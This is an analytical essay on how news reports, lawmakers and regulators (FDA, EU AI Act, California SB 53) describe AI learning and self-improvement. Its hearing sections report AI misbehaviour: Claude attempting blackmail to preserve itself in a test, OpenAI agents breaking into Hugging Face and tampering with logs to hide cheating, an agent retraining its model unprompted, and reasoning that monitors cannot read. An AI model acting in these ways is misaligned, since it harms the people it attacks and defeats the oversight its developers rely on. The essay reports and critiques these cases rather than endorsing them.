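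That statement is right about the weights of most chatbots and is a reasonable reply to Altman. But it was already out of date as a claim about all AI, because researchers had published systems that update their weights during use and agents that rewrite their own scaffolds. It could also wrongly reassure readers about assistants whose stored notes and software do change.

Many of the dismissive comments on Slashdot were about what AI can do rather than whether it learns. One user wrote in 2024 that language models have "zero reasoning ability and cannot get that ability". This is a version of the "just autocomplete" view in Lin's list of misconceptions, and the mathematical proofs of 2026 make it hard to defend except as a claim about what "reasoning" means. Another user had a better reason for dismissing a story about AI's lack of independent learning. The user said OpenAI had deliberately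 kept ChatGPT from learning on its own because of Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot that had picked up abusive language from the public. That user understood that fixed weights are a design choice that a company could change.

*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that the image of AI as a parrot "might dampen the demand for regulation". That is plausible, since a parrot seems harmless, but the paper doesn't test it. Critics of AI companies often use the same image to argue for more regulation, on the grounds that unreliable text generators shouldn't make important decisions.

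The table sorts the main examples by what a reader would probably think had changed. It can't show whether alarming or reassuring mistakes are more common, because the examples are clear cases, not a random sample.

| Example | What the words suggest changed | What changed in fact | Effect on the apparent risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, January 2026: learning after release is recursive self-improvement | A released model's weights, leading to ever better AI | Nothing yet; Google was exploring the idea | Larger or smaller, depending on the reader |
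| Associated Press, September 2026: models "teaching themselves" | The model, by its own efforts | New models, which people train with AI's help | Larger, until the definitions further down |
| Stuff, July 2026: models can edit the code they are made with | The model itself, as if it were a program | Training code and scaffolds; new weights need a training run | Larger, until the article mentions slow cycles |
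| Slashdot, August 2024: model "modified its own code" | The AI's own program | Probably the code of an experiment | Larger |
| AllSides, June 2025: model "rewrote its own code" | The model itself | A file in the test environment | Larger for self-modification; the shutdown problem was real |
| University of Sydney, July 2026: AI can't "learn" on the run | Nothing | Notes and scaffolds, and in some systems weights | Smaller |
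| Slashdot user, August 2024: models can't gain reasoning ability | Nothing important | Later training greatly improved models' results | Smaller |

### Where the wording began

Journalists are only partly to blame, because Sakana, Socher and Altman all supplied striking phrases. Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, said in March 2026 that people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop". Such remarks also advertise a company's progress. Scientific American quotes a more exact description from Anthropic's Jack Clark, who wrote that AI was not yet improving itself but had become AI that "improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy". Clark's wording would make a duller headline than "AI rewrites its own code", but it specifies what changes (parts of a successor) and leaves room for people.

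The image of a program that rewrites itself is older than any of these companies. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Yudkowsky's seed AI and Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, both of which were meant to change their own code. The image fits those designs, but writers who use it for today's models are applying it to a different technology.

Researchers also use "recursive self-improvement" more freely than their experiments justify. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) covers 114 studies of self-improving systems, 90 of which applied the term to their own systems. Only 26 of those 90 claimed that the system had become better at making improvements, which is what makes self-improvement recursive. Researchers can test that claim by giving the earlier and later versions of the improving procedure the same starting system and the same budget,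 then comparing what each produces. Only four of the 26 studies did this.

Most of the other papers compared procedures in some way, and a system can be useful without being recursive. But a journalist who takes the term "recursive" from the title of such a paper may mislead readers about what the experiment found, even while repeating the researchers' claim accurately.

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Coxon posted that the company and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) reports that the post went viral and brought the subject to a broader audience. It also quotes the website of a company called Recursive, which promises "safe, self-improving superintelligence". Coxon used the phrase as a warning, while Recursive uses it as a sales pitch. Readers can't tell from either statement whether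 the system would edit its own weights, rewrite its scaffold or train a successor.

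## Testimony and statements by lawmakers

On March 26, 2023, Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote on Twitter that ChatGPT "taught itself to do advanced chemistry" (reprinted in Gizmodo, 2023). He said that nobody had programmed it to learn the subject, and that it had "decided to teach itself" and then made its knowledge available to anyone who asked. The post mistakenly describes training as something a model does to itself. Murphy's later record makes it possible to check whether this mistake affected his proposals.

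OpenAI's engineers trained ChatGPT on text that included a lot of chemistry, and predicting the last word of "sodium and chlorine combine to form table ___" takes some knowledge of the subject. The model didn't choose the text or start the training run, so it did not teach itself chemistry or decide to learn it. OpenAI also made the model's knowledge available, as Bender told Gizmodo, by giving it an interface where people can ask questions.

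But Murphy was right that nobody wrote the rules of chemistry into ChatGPT. Abilities like this come from training, so developers can't list in advance everything a new model will be able to do. That is a good reason to test models before release, and Murphy could have given it without saying that ChatGPT had decided anything.

Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, replied that the post was "dangerously misinformed" and that every sentence in it was incorrect. In *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News*, her account of the dispute, she explains that no agent inside the chatbot decides to do anything and that its training data included chemistry. Both objections are sound, but calling every sentence incorrect is too harsh. The post's sentence about programming is defensible, and its closing words, "We aren't ready", are an opinion about government.

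Some of the corrections also contained mistakes. The Daily Beast's *This Tweet Is Proof Lawmakers Aren’t Ready for the AI Boom* said that ChatGPT can't teach itself anything because it is a predictive text bot like the one on a phone. Lin lists this "just autocomplete" view as a misconception.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University and former White House adviser, was more worried about the effect on policy. He told VentureBeat that fear of a sentient AI that doesn't exist distracts people from the harm that automated systems already do. As an example, he said that Black taxpayers were audited at three times the rate of white taxpayers. Hoes and Gilardi's later experiments give little support to this claim about distraction, but they tested the public, not senators. Senators may be affected differently because they have time for only a limited number of hearings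 and bills.

Venkatasubramanian thought Murphy was sincere but had fallen for an organised fear-mongering campaign, though he couldn't say who was behind it. The Daily Beast's reporting suggests a simpler explanation, as an unnamed source said Murphy's claim came from a presentation by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group. Murphy may still have added the word "decided" himself.

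Murphy replied that he knew AI doesn't learn or teach itself like a human, and that he was "using shorthand". He accused his critics of trying to bully policymakers away from regulating technology. Mitchell found this strange, since she and many of the other critics wanted the same kind of transparency from companies as he did. "Taught itself" could be shorthand for an ability that developers hadn't aimed for, though "decided" is harder to explain that way, and a forty-word post is too short to establish what Murphy believed.

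### What Murphy proposed later

Within hours of the post, Murphy gave a different reason for concern, saying that handing so many human functions to AI could be disastrous. That reason has held up better than his claim about chemistry. In a June 2025 essay, he called it a "fraud" to claim that regulation would make America lose a race with China, as Axios (2025) reported. He also accused companies of racing to release "job-killing AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks). Murphy told Perrigo (2025), in *TIME100 AI 2025*, that taking the threat to jobs seriously would be good politics for either party.

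In a 2025 speech quoted by Capitol Releases, Senator Chris Murphy said that the AI industry had "fully captured" the Trump administration. He also suggested requiring experts to approve AI products before teachers use them in class, according to a statement from his office. In autumn 2026, he and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, announced a bill to punish developers whose AI agents hack into other people's computers, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

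None of these proposals depends on models teaching themselves. In 2023 Murphy said he wasn't talking about AI "going rogue". By 2026 he was, but by then AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Those incidents explain the change better than his mistaken belief that a model had taught itself chemistry. That mistake might still have first drawn him to the subject, but his proposals don't show whether it did.

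### How researchers have studied hearings

Hearings are better evidence than posts, because witnesses can correct lawmakers and lawmakers can ask what witnesses mean. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) systematically examines six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings lasted 15 hours in total, and 21 people testified. Leach grouped short passages by theme and found three widely shared beliefs: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies must lead it to protect American values.

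None of the three beliefs is about AI changing itself. This is only weak evidence that the subject rarely came up, because Leach was looking for industry influence, not technical mistakes.

Leach found that senators dropped the qualifications from what companies told them. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI might one day help cure cancer but that current systems couldn't. In July, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", as if it were already happening. Blumenthal may not have got the idea from Altman, but the example shows that lawmakers can exaggerate AI's benefits as well as its dangers.

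Leach's paper also contains one of the confusions discussed earlier, the claim that AI models copy instead of learning. Two months after the paper's publication, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture with a proof it could not have copied.

No published study seems to have counted how often lawmakers confuse training with self-modification. *C-QUERI* (2025) contains transcripts of 16,130 congressional hearings, but it stops in April 2022, before ChatGPT. Researchers built *CoCoHD* (2024), another collection, partly to trace how language changes across hearings. With newer transcripts, someone could find every use of "self-improving" or "taught itself" and classify what the speaker meant. Official transcripts appear between two months and two years after a hearing, so a study of recent hearings would have to wait.

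Until then, the evidence consists of individual passages. Those below come from prominent hearings on advanced AI, where claims about AI building or changing itself were most likely to come up. They show which meanings of self-improvement lawmakers hear and how witnesses respond, but not how common any mistake is in Congress.

Witnesses' topics also depend on who invites them. The security expert Bruce Schneier recalls in *Hearing on the Federal Government and AI* (2025) that Democrats specifically asked him to discuss the risks of feeding government data into AI.

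### Early hearings and a clip from *The Matrix*

The Washington Times (2023) reported that the Senate hearing of May 16, 2023, began with a speech written by ChatGPT and read by software imitating Senator Blumenthal's voice. Altman then contrasted releasing AI gradually with building a "super powerful AI system in secret" and "dropping it on the world all at once". In that scenario, the shock comes from a company's secrecy and doesn't require the system to improve itself.

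Blumenthal opened the July hearing by warning of engineered diseases, interference with nuclear weapons and lost jobs. According to the Office of Senator Blumenthal, he wanted a regulatory agency that would also pay for research into countermeasures. In his written testimony (2023), the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked how people could keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves. That question is equally hard whether engineers or AI build such entities, so it doesn't depend on any view about self-improvement.

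In June 2025, the House committee on competition with China held a hearing called *Algorithms and Authoritarians*. Its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, played a clip from *The Matrix*, a film in which machines fight the last humans. He described the machines as a form of AGI, meaning AI that "meets or exceeds human capabilities and can take action without human intervention".

This definition combines two separate properties, expert-level ability and autonomy. A model can match human experts while doing only what people ask, and a simple trading program can act on its own without that ability. The definition also doesn't mention self-improvement, which many people fear about AGI. None of the three witnesses corrected the definition in their opening statements.

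Jack Clark of Anthropic qualified some of Krishnamoorthi's later claims. When the congressman said that Claude could accurately guess what someone had left out of a diary, Clark answered that this was "sometimes" accurate. Krishnamoorthi then described an experiment in which an AI called Alex could save itself by letting a man called Kyle die, and asked whether Alex had chosen to "essentially, kill the human". Clark said that Anthropic puts its models in extreme situations to study what they do. Krishnamoorthi took that as a yes, and Clark said "Correct." Someone who heard only the last few words would not know that this was a test scenario.

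Clark's wording was also ambiguous. He told the committee that Claude had tried to blackmail an executive at a fictional company "in an attempt to preserve itself", and added that Anthropic had seen the behaviour only in an extreme experiment. The quoted phrase could mean that Claude wanted to survive, or only that the threat would have kept the model in use. The experiment supports the second reading better, though the behaviour is worrying either way.

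Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about automated AI research and the strategic surprise it could cause. Mowshowitz, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, praised the question but complained that the hearing was still obsessed with beating China. Much of the hearing was about Chinese spying, smuggled chips and DeepSeek's handling of American data. The case for tracking exported chips, for example, does not depend on the mention of *The Matrix*.

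Another witness, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, distinguished a commercial and military race with China from a race towards superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time". He wanted the United States to win the first, but also to consider talks with China if uncontrollable AI seemed close. Someone who hears only about "the AI race" could miss that winning one race might make the other more dangerous.

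### Private briefings

Lawmakers also learn about AI outside public hearings. Krishnamoorthi knew about the diary because Clark had told him in an earlier meeting, and his staff had written the test questions for Claude and DeepSeek that he showed the committee. In 2023, senators invited experts to a series of AI Insight Forums. Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, argued in his *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023) that people should expect to lose control to very capable AI.

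*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article on Representative Min's website, describes a discussion among members of a House subcommittee in April. One member worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, another about fake pornographic images of real people, and a third about AI refusing on moral grounds to let soldiers use lethal force. The third worry is a fear of losing control, but it doesn't involve AI improving itself.

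In September 2026, dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes Coxon as saying that people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two current Anthropic employees said much the same. The members were reacting to insiders' fear of extinction, which they could take seriously without having a theory of how AI improves.

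One senior Democrat told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that extreme predictions usually undermine a person's credibility. The same lawmaker supported a special committee on AI so that other people could "do that work for me". A lawmaker who delegates this work may never hear an explanation of weights or training, and will have to decide which experts to trust.

Senator Bernie Sanders arranged an hour-long private briefing for senators on September 16. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the speakers as Hinton, Cotra and Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, with nobody from the leading AI companies. A week later Sanders presented a bill to ban superintelligence, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Solender had reported Sanders's plan for the bill five days before the briefing,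 so the experts didn't give him the idea there. They may have won over other senators or affected the bill's details.

### The hearing on rogue agents

On September 30, a Senate subcommittee led by Hawley held the hearing *Rogue AI* (2026). Its main subject was a July break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Chris Painter of METR testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test. He said that about 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and about 700 took part in the attack, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

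The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some tried to hide their cheating by interfering with logs. By Painter's account, they could do all this without changing their weights or building a successor. A group of agents can apparently become more dangerous just by sharing what they find, which is a reason not to treat self-improvement as the only warning sign.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, spoke more directly about self-improvement than any other witness. In his spoken statement, published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he said that AI writes almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. He added that the companies were only starting to train AI to do the rest of the research, which makes clear that AI writing code is not the same as AI building itself. He put the chance that the companies would succeed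 by the end of 2028 at about 50%. In November, his group moved that forecast to an earlier date.

Kokotajlo warned against "putting AIs in charge of making the AIs that make the AIs", and so on down to the AI that people use. He meant a chain of AIs, each training the next. On its own, the phrase could suggest machines that reproduce without factories, chips or owners. But he also compared the people at a company using such a chain to a board of directors, because they would keep formal control but depend on what the AI told them.

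LaCasse's report blurred this argument by saying that AI-written code "will eventually produce" swarms of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. Kokotajlo had said that companies would have such swarms if they automated AI research, which he had carefully distinguished from coding. The report left out the condition and presented the code as the cause.

One of Kokotajlo's recommendations was to cut the share of computing power that AI companies use for AI research. He said that OpenAI and Anthropic use about half of theirs this way, and that reducing it to, for example, 10% would slow the race to automate that research. The cut makes sense if better AI comes from experiments and training runs, which need a lot of chips. It would do much less against a program that could make itself smarter by editing a few lines of its own code. A senator who pictured only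 that kind of program might reject a useful rule or expect too much from it.

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, also expected companies to be able to develop fully automated AI researchers within two years. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked him how far AI was from communicating in a form people couldn't clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. He explained that researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in text that wasn't entirely English and that people couldn't fully understand. Gallego might have pictured machines inventing a secret language instead. Whatever its cause, such text makes it harder to monitor AI by reading its reasoning.

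### Liability and China

The senators spent much of the hearing on who should pay for damage caused by AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley called agents "a product" and said their makers should be responsible if they build them recklessly. This argument applies even if nobody knows how the agent learned to do harm, just as a carmaker can be liable for faulty brakes even if nobody at the company knows exactly why they failed.

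Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, explained that the nature of AI does matter under some criminal laws, including laws on hacking, which require proof of intent because legislators wrote them for human offenders. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers without being told to, a prosecutor may find no person who intended the crime. Ohm proposed strict liability for agents that cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure, meaning the responsible company pays even if it was careful and meant no harm.

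A court applying that rule wouldn't have to ask whether the agent "decided" anything. Without the rule, a developer might argue that the agent made its own choice, so human-like language could help the companies. In a 2023 statement that Mitchell quotes, Bender and her co-authors made the related point that accountability lies with the builders and not with their "artifacts". Mistaking a model for an independent person could therefore weaken regulation as well as encourage it.

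Lawmakers also disagreed about what China would do. Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that China wouldn't pause if America did, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, worried about a competitive disadvantage. Gallego doubted that a government that tightly restricts the internet would let rogue agents operate freely. This disagreement would remain even if every senator understood how AI models are trained.

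Some of the most practical evidence was unrelated to advanced AI. Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos described how an AI system had helped someone attack a Mexican water utility by rapidly trying thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette said AI was making such attacks faster and easier but not creating new kinds of attack. He asked for better information-sharing and a clearer federal contact for utilities under attack.

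### The California hearing

On October 27, a California Assembly committee reviewing SB 53, the state's 2025 AI safety law, questioned company executives and experts about agents that had escaped their developers' control. The chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it wasn't acceptable to let companies put models "into the wild" and then accept the consequences (Leathley 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). She promised a package of bills.

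Taken literally, "into the wild" means release to the public. A rule that applied only at release would not cover the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were taking part in OpenAI's own test, or the risk Kokotajlo described, which comes from models that a company may use only internally, to build the next ones. Bauer-Kahan may have meant any contact between a model and the outside world, which would include agents that break out of a test, but the spoken phrase, like Murphy's "shorthand", is too short to settle this.

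Lawmakers disagree about whether AI companies should help write the rules. At the California hearing, lawmakers asked the companies to help draft new ones, while Hawley had earlier told his subcommittee that the companies shouldn't write any. On December 7, California senators introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Bauer-Kahan's remark about models in the wild doesn't indicate what "self-improving" should cover, so its scope has to come from the bills' definitions.

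## Existing rules for models that change

Several years before lawmakers proposed rules on self-improving AI, regulators had to deal with software that keeps learning after release. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, published its ideas for regulating such software in 2019. Those ideas and later rules in Europe and California show how many technical distinctions legal texts preserve.

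### Locked and adaptive medical software

The FDA's discussion paper *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* contrasts "locked" algorithms with adaptive ones. A locked algorithm gives the same result each time it gets the same input and "does not change with use". An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same scan could get one result in March and another in June. Most AI devices the agency had cleared by 2019 were locked.

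The paper also divides adaptation into two stages, learning and updating. Learning determines how the algorithm will change, for example from new cases in its training data. Updating puts the new version into use. A program could therefore learn from scans for a month without affecting patients, and a regulator could require tests before the update.

The definition of "locked" works well for a program that classifies images but less well for a chatbot. A chatbot's software usually picks each word partly at random, so a model with fixed weights doesn't change with use but can still give different answers to the same question. If the product also stores notes about its users, it changes with use even though its weights don't. An FDA glossary, which has no legal force, adds that a locked model's "parameters or configuration cannot be updated", but it's unclear whether stored notes count as configuration.

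Normally, a manufacturer has to apply to the agency again before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A device that learns continuously would need constant new applications. The 2019 paper therefore suggested letting manufacturers get approval for certain changes in advance, through a "predetermined change control plan". Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022.

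A plan is optional and has three parts: a list of the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, explains how to use one. The manufacturer first checks whether the change is on the list, then whether the plan's methods were followed and its performance targets met. If the change passes these checks, the manufacturer records it and doesn't need a new application. Otherwise the ordinary rules apply, and they usually require a new application.

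The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), consists of recommendations, although the 2022 law behind it is binding. The previous version, transcribed by the consulting firm Innolitics in *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), covers both manual changes, which involve human review or decisions, and automatic ones, which it calls "continuous learning". According to *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025), a summary by the law firm Ballard Spahr, the agency still wants to know which kind a manufacturer plans.

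### Learning after release in the EU

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, makes a similar distinction in its definition of AI. Under the definition, quoted in Weitzel's legal study *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Because of the word "may", a system with fixed weights still counts as AI, and "after deployment" separates learning in use from earlier training. An explanatory note in the Act describes adaptiveness as a self-learning capacity that lets a system change while in use.

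The Act also requires "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices, to go through their safety assessment again after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if it was "not foreseen or planned" in the first assessment and either affects the system's compliance with the Act or changes its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes that the manufacturer determined in advance and documented don't count as substantial, which is similar to the American solution.

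These duties are not yet fully in effect. The original timetable applies them to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but the EU has moved to postpone that date to August 2028.

### One diagnostic model under both sets of rules

Suppose two companies sell software that looks for tumours in lung scans. Company A retrains its model every quarter, tests it and sends the same new version to every hospital. In each hospital, Company B's software updates its own weights every night using the diagnoses doctors entered that day. Both companies have promised regulators that their software will detect at least 92% of tumours.

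| | Company A: quarterly retraining | Company B: nightly self-updating |
|---|---|---|
| US, without a plan | A new application for each update that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | The same, which makes nightly updates impractical |
| US, with an approved plan | No new application if the update follows the plan and meets its targets | The same, but software has to run the tests |
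| EU, planned update | Not a substantial modification, because the company planned it | Not a substantial modification, under the rule for systems that continue to learn |
| EU, unplanned extension to children | New assessment, because the intended purpose has changed | The same |

The legal results are similar, but Company B would find it much harder to satisfy a regulator. After a year, Company A has released four versions. If Company B has 200 customers, it has produced 200 × 365 = 73,000, which is too many for anyone to examine individually, so a regulator can only approve the process that produces them.

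Company B's tests are also less precise. If Company A tests each version on 2,000 scans with tumours, the standard error of its detection rate (the typical size of a chance error) is about 0.6 percentage points. A single hospital might have only 100 such scans, which gives a standard error of about 2.7 points. The detection rate of Company B's software could therefore fall from 92% to 89% without the nightly test clearly showing it.

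The nightly updates also create a feedback loop, because the doctors see the software's result before they enter a diagnosis. If the software misses 8 of 100 tumours and the doctors notice only 3 of those, the other 5 scans enter the training data with the label "healthy". The next version then learns from those wrong labels. The AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems that continue to learn to remove this risk or reduce it as far as possible.

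Both sets of rules apply whether or not the software "decided" to change. The EU's definition of a substantial modification also does not depend on who makes the change, so it would cover a high-risk system whose agent retrained its model without being told to, as the coding agent in Irregular's experiments did. But these rules apply only to medical devices or other high-risk uses, not to every chatbot or to an AI company's internal research.

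### Published weights and open-source code

The AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and it treats weights separately from code. Makers of these models must keep technical documentation and give some of it to companies that build on the models. They are exempt from these documentation duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, along with information on its structure and use. Even then, they need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

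A company that publishes only its training code doesn't qualify for the Act's exemption, because outsiders couldn't run or study the finished model. But the exemption doesn't require companies to publish that code. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, set a stricter standard for open-source AI in 2024, which requires the weights, the training code and detailed information about the data. Olmo 3 gives outsiders much more to check than the Act's exemption requires, because its data, code and logs are public.

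The exemption for openly licensed models doesn't apply to those with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. The Act presumes a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune them and nobody can recall the copies, so an open licence doesn't make the model safer.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines also cover companies that modify somebody else's general-purpose model. Such a company takes on a maker's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. This spares small firms that fine-tune a model for their customers. But computing power is an imperfect measure of change, since a small, targeted edit improved the accuracy of the model that edited its own weights.

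### Why a rule on source code may miss the weights

The United States briefly controlled exports of model weights directly. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced models, those trained with at least 10^26 operations, to many countries. The rule exempted published weights, which anyone abroad could already download, and unpublished models less powerful than the best published one.

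The department created a new entry for weights in its control list and put it under "technology" instead of "software". That choice makes sense because US export rules define source code as "a convenient expression of one or more processes" that a programming system can turn into something a computer can execute. Training code and scaffolds fit this definition, but weights don't fit it well because they are numbers that a program uses.

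In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The department objected to the burden on companies and the harm to relations with other countries, not to the distinction between weights and code.

A ban on exporting only "AI source code" would still allow a company to keep its training code at home and send the weights abroad, where the recipient could run them with freely available software. If the ban covered only weights, a company could still export an improved scaffold like the Darwin Gödel Machine's.

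It is also unclear whether rules on inspecting source code cover a model's weights. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, which took effect in 2020, limits when a government can demand a company's source code or an "algorithm expressed in that source code". An AI company might argue that this protects its weights too. A regulator could answer that training produced the weights and that no source code expresses them. A court might accept either argument, but it would be more likely to accept the company's if it thought the agreement was meant to protect trade secrets. Lawmakers can avoid such disputes by naming weights in the text.

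### Loss of control in California's SB 53

California's SB 53 defines model weights in terms an engineer could use unchanged. The law, in force since January 1, 2026, requires the most advanced AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first law of its kind in the United States. Its definitions, which Counsel Stack reproduces, describe a model weight as a numerical parameter that is "adjusted through training" and helps determine how inputs become outputs.

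SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the law applies. Changes to a scaffold don't count towards the total, however much they improve the system. The law also counts only modifications that "the developer applies". If an agent retrained a model on its own initiative, the developer could argue that it hadn't applied the change, although a court might well treat work the agent did on the developer's computers as the developer's own.

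Weitzel points out a more basic problem with such thresholds: a model that keeps learning after release is never fully trained, so there is no clear point to stop counting the computing power used in training. "Reasoning" models also use much of their computing power after training, so a small one could become highly capable while staying below the limit.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", if this contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over a billion dollars in damage. This covers loss of control whether or not the model is conscious or improves itself. The definition also covers unsupervised conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". Because those crimes usually require intent, a court might have to imagine what a human who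 did the same thing would have intended.

The list of incidents that developers must report is narrower than the list of risks. Loss of control and unauthorised modification of a model's weights count only if they cause death or bodily injury. If an agent secretly retrained itself and nobody got hurt, the developer would have to report it only if it fell under another heading. It might fall under the heading for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but that heading requires evidence of a materially greater catastrophic risk and excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. Log tampering like that in the Hugging Face attack might qualify, because the test there was not meant to provoke deception.

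Technical confusion doesn't seem to explain these gaps. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists amendments that limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm", cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed whistleblower protections for contractors. These amendments look like concessions to companies, and a lawmaker who fully understood model weights could have voted for all of them.

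SB 53's definitions don't mention automated AI research, but the law partly covers it through its rules on internal use. The law defines "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party, so a model that a company uses only to build its successor isn't deployed. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's development and use as well as its deployment. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, developers have to explain in their frameworks how they secure unreleased weights and govern internal use. Large developers also have to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A company that lets AI agents run its research therefore has to consider the catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to measure how much of the research the agents do.

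### The European code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, deals with automated research more directly. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk and requires signatories to assess four kinds of risk, including loss of control. The code defines this as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include self-improvement and a model autonomously creating or improving other AI.

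The code also lists capabilities that companies should consider when they look for further risks, with separate entries for self-improvement and the automation of AI research. News reports often merge the two. The code doesn't define either precisely, so a company still has to judge whether a model that rewrites its own tools is "self-improving".

Signatories to the code have to update their reports to the EU when a model's capabilities change materially, for example through more training or access to new tools. Because the rule includes tools, it covers improvements to the scaffold, which a limit on training operations misses. The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine companies was due to follow a year later. A company that refuses to sign the code still has to comply with the Act.

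### Where comparisons with people survive

Legal definitions of AI itself are less careful than these rules. In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2020), Krafft, Young and colleagues surveyed AI researchers and reviewed policy documents. The researchers preferred definitions based on what systems do technically, while the documents more often compared AI with human thought or behaviour. Krafft's team warned that definitions based on human comparisons fit imagined future systems better than those already in use, and so could draw attention away from present harms.

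Weitzel's study is newer and covers 100 policies from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. Of these, 36 define AI partly by its likeness to people, 46 mention learning or adapting, and 32 don't define AI at all. Most of those that mention learning don't specify whether they mean training before release or learning afterwards. Weitzel thinks they should, because a model that keeps learning becomes less and less like the one its developer delivered, which affects who should be responsible for the harm it causes.

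These counts include strategies and international declarations as well as binding laws. Weitzel collected the documents from news reports, law firms and similar sources, so the sample may not be representative. A law that fines people for misusing AI needs to define the term, unlike a declaration that promises cooperation on AI.

Definitions based on human likeness can be both too broad and too narrow. Weitzel gives the example of ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot whose script fitted on a page and a half. It mostly matched keywords and repeated users' statements as questions, but many people thought it was intelligent. A law on human-like machines might cover ELIZA but miss a powerful system that designs computer chips and never talks to anyone.

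Other definitions are too broad for a different reason. Weitzel argues that about a quarter of the jurisdictions use wording that would cover a sundial, which turns an input (the angle of the sun) into an output (the time). A judge would probably reject that reading, but a company can't rely on that when making plans.

Weitzel also objects to definitions of AI that refer to "human-defined objectives", arguing that a rogue system that pursued its own goals would no longer count as AI and would escape the rules meant to control it. That reading seems too strict, because the usual wording covers a system that "can" produce outputs for objectives that people set, and a system doesn't lose that ability when it starts to pursue something else. SB 53 avoids the problem by referring to "explicit or implicit objectives". Weitzel thinks this wording has the same flaw, because an implicit objective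 must follow from an explicit one, but a court could also read it to include goals that a model picked up in training.

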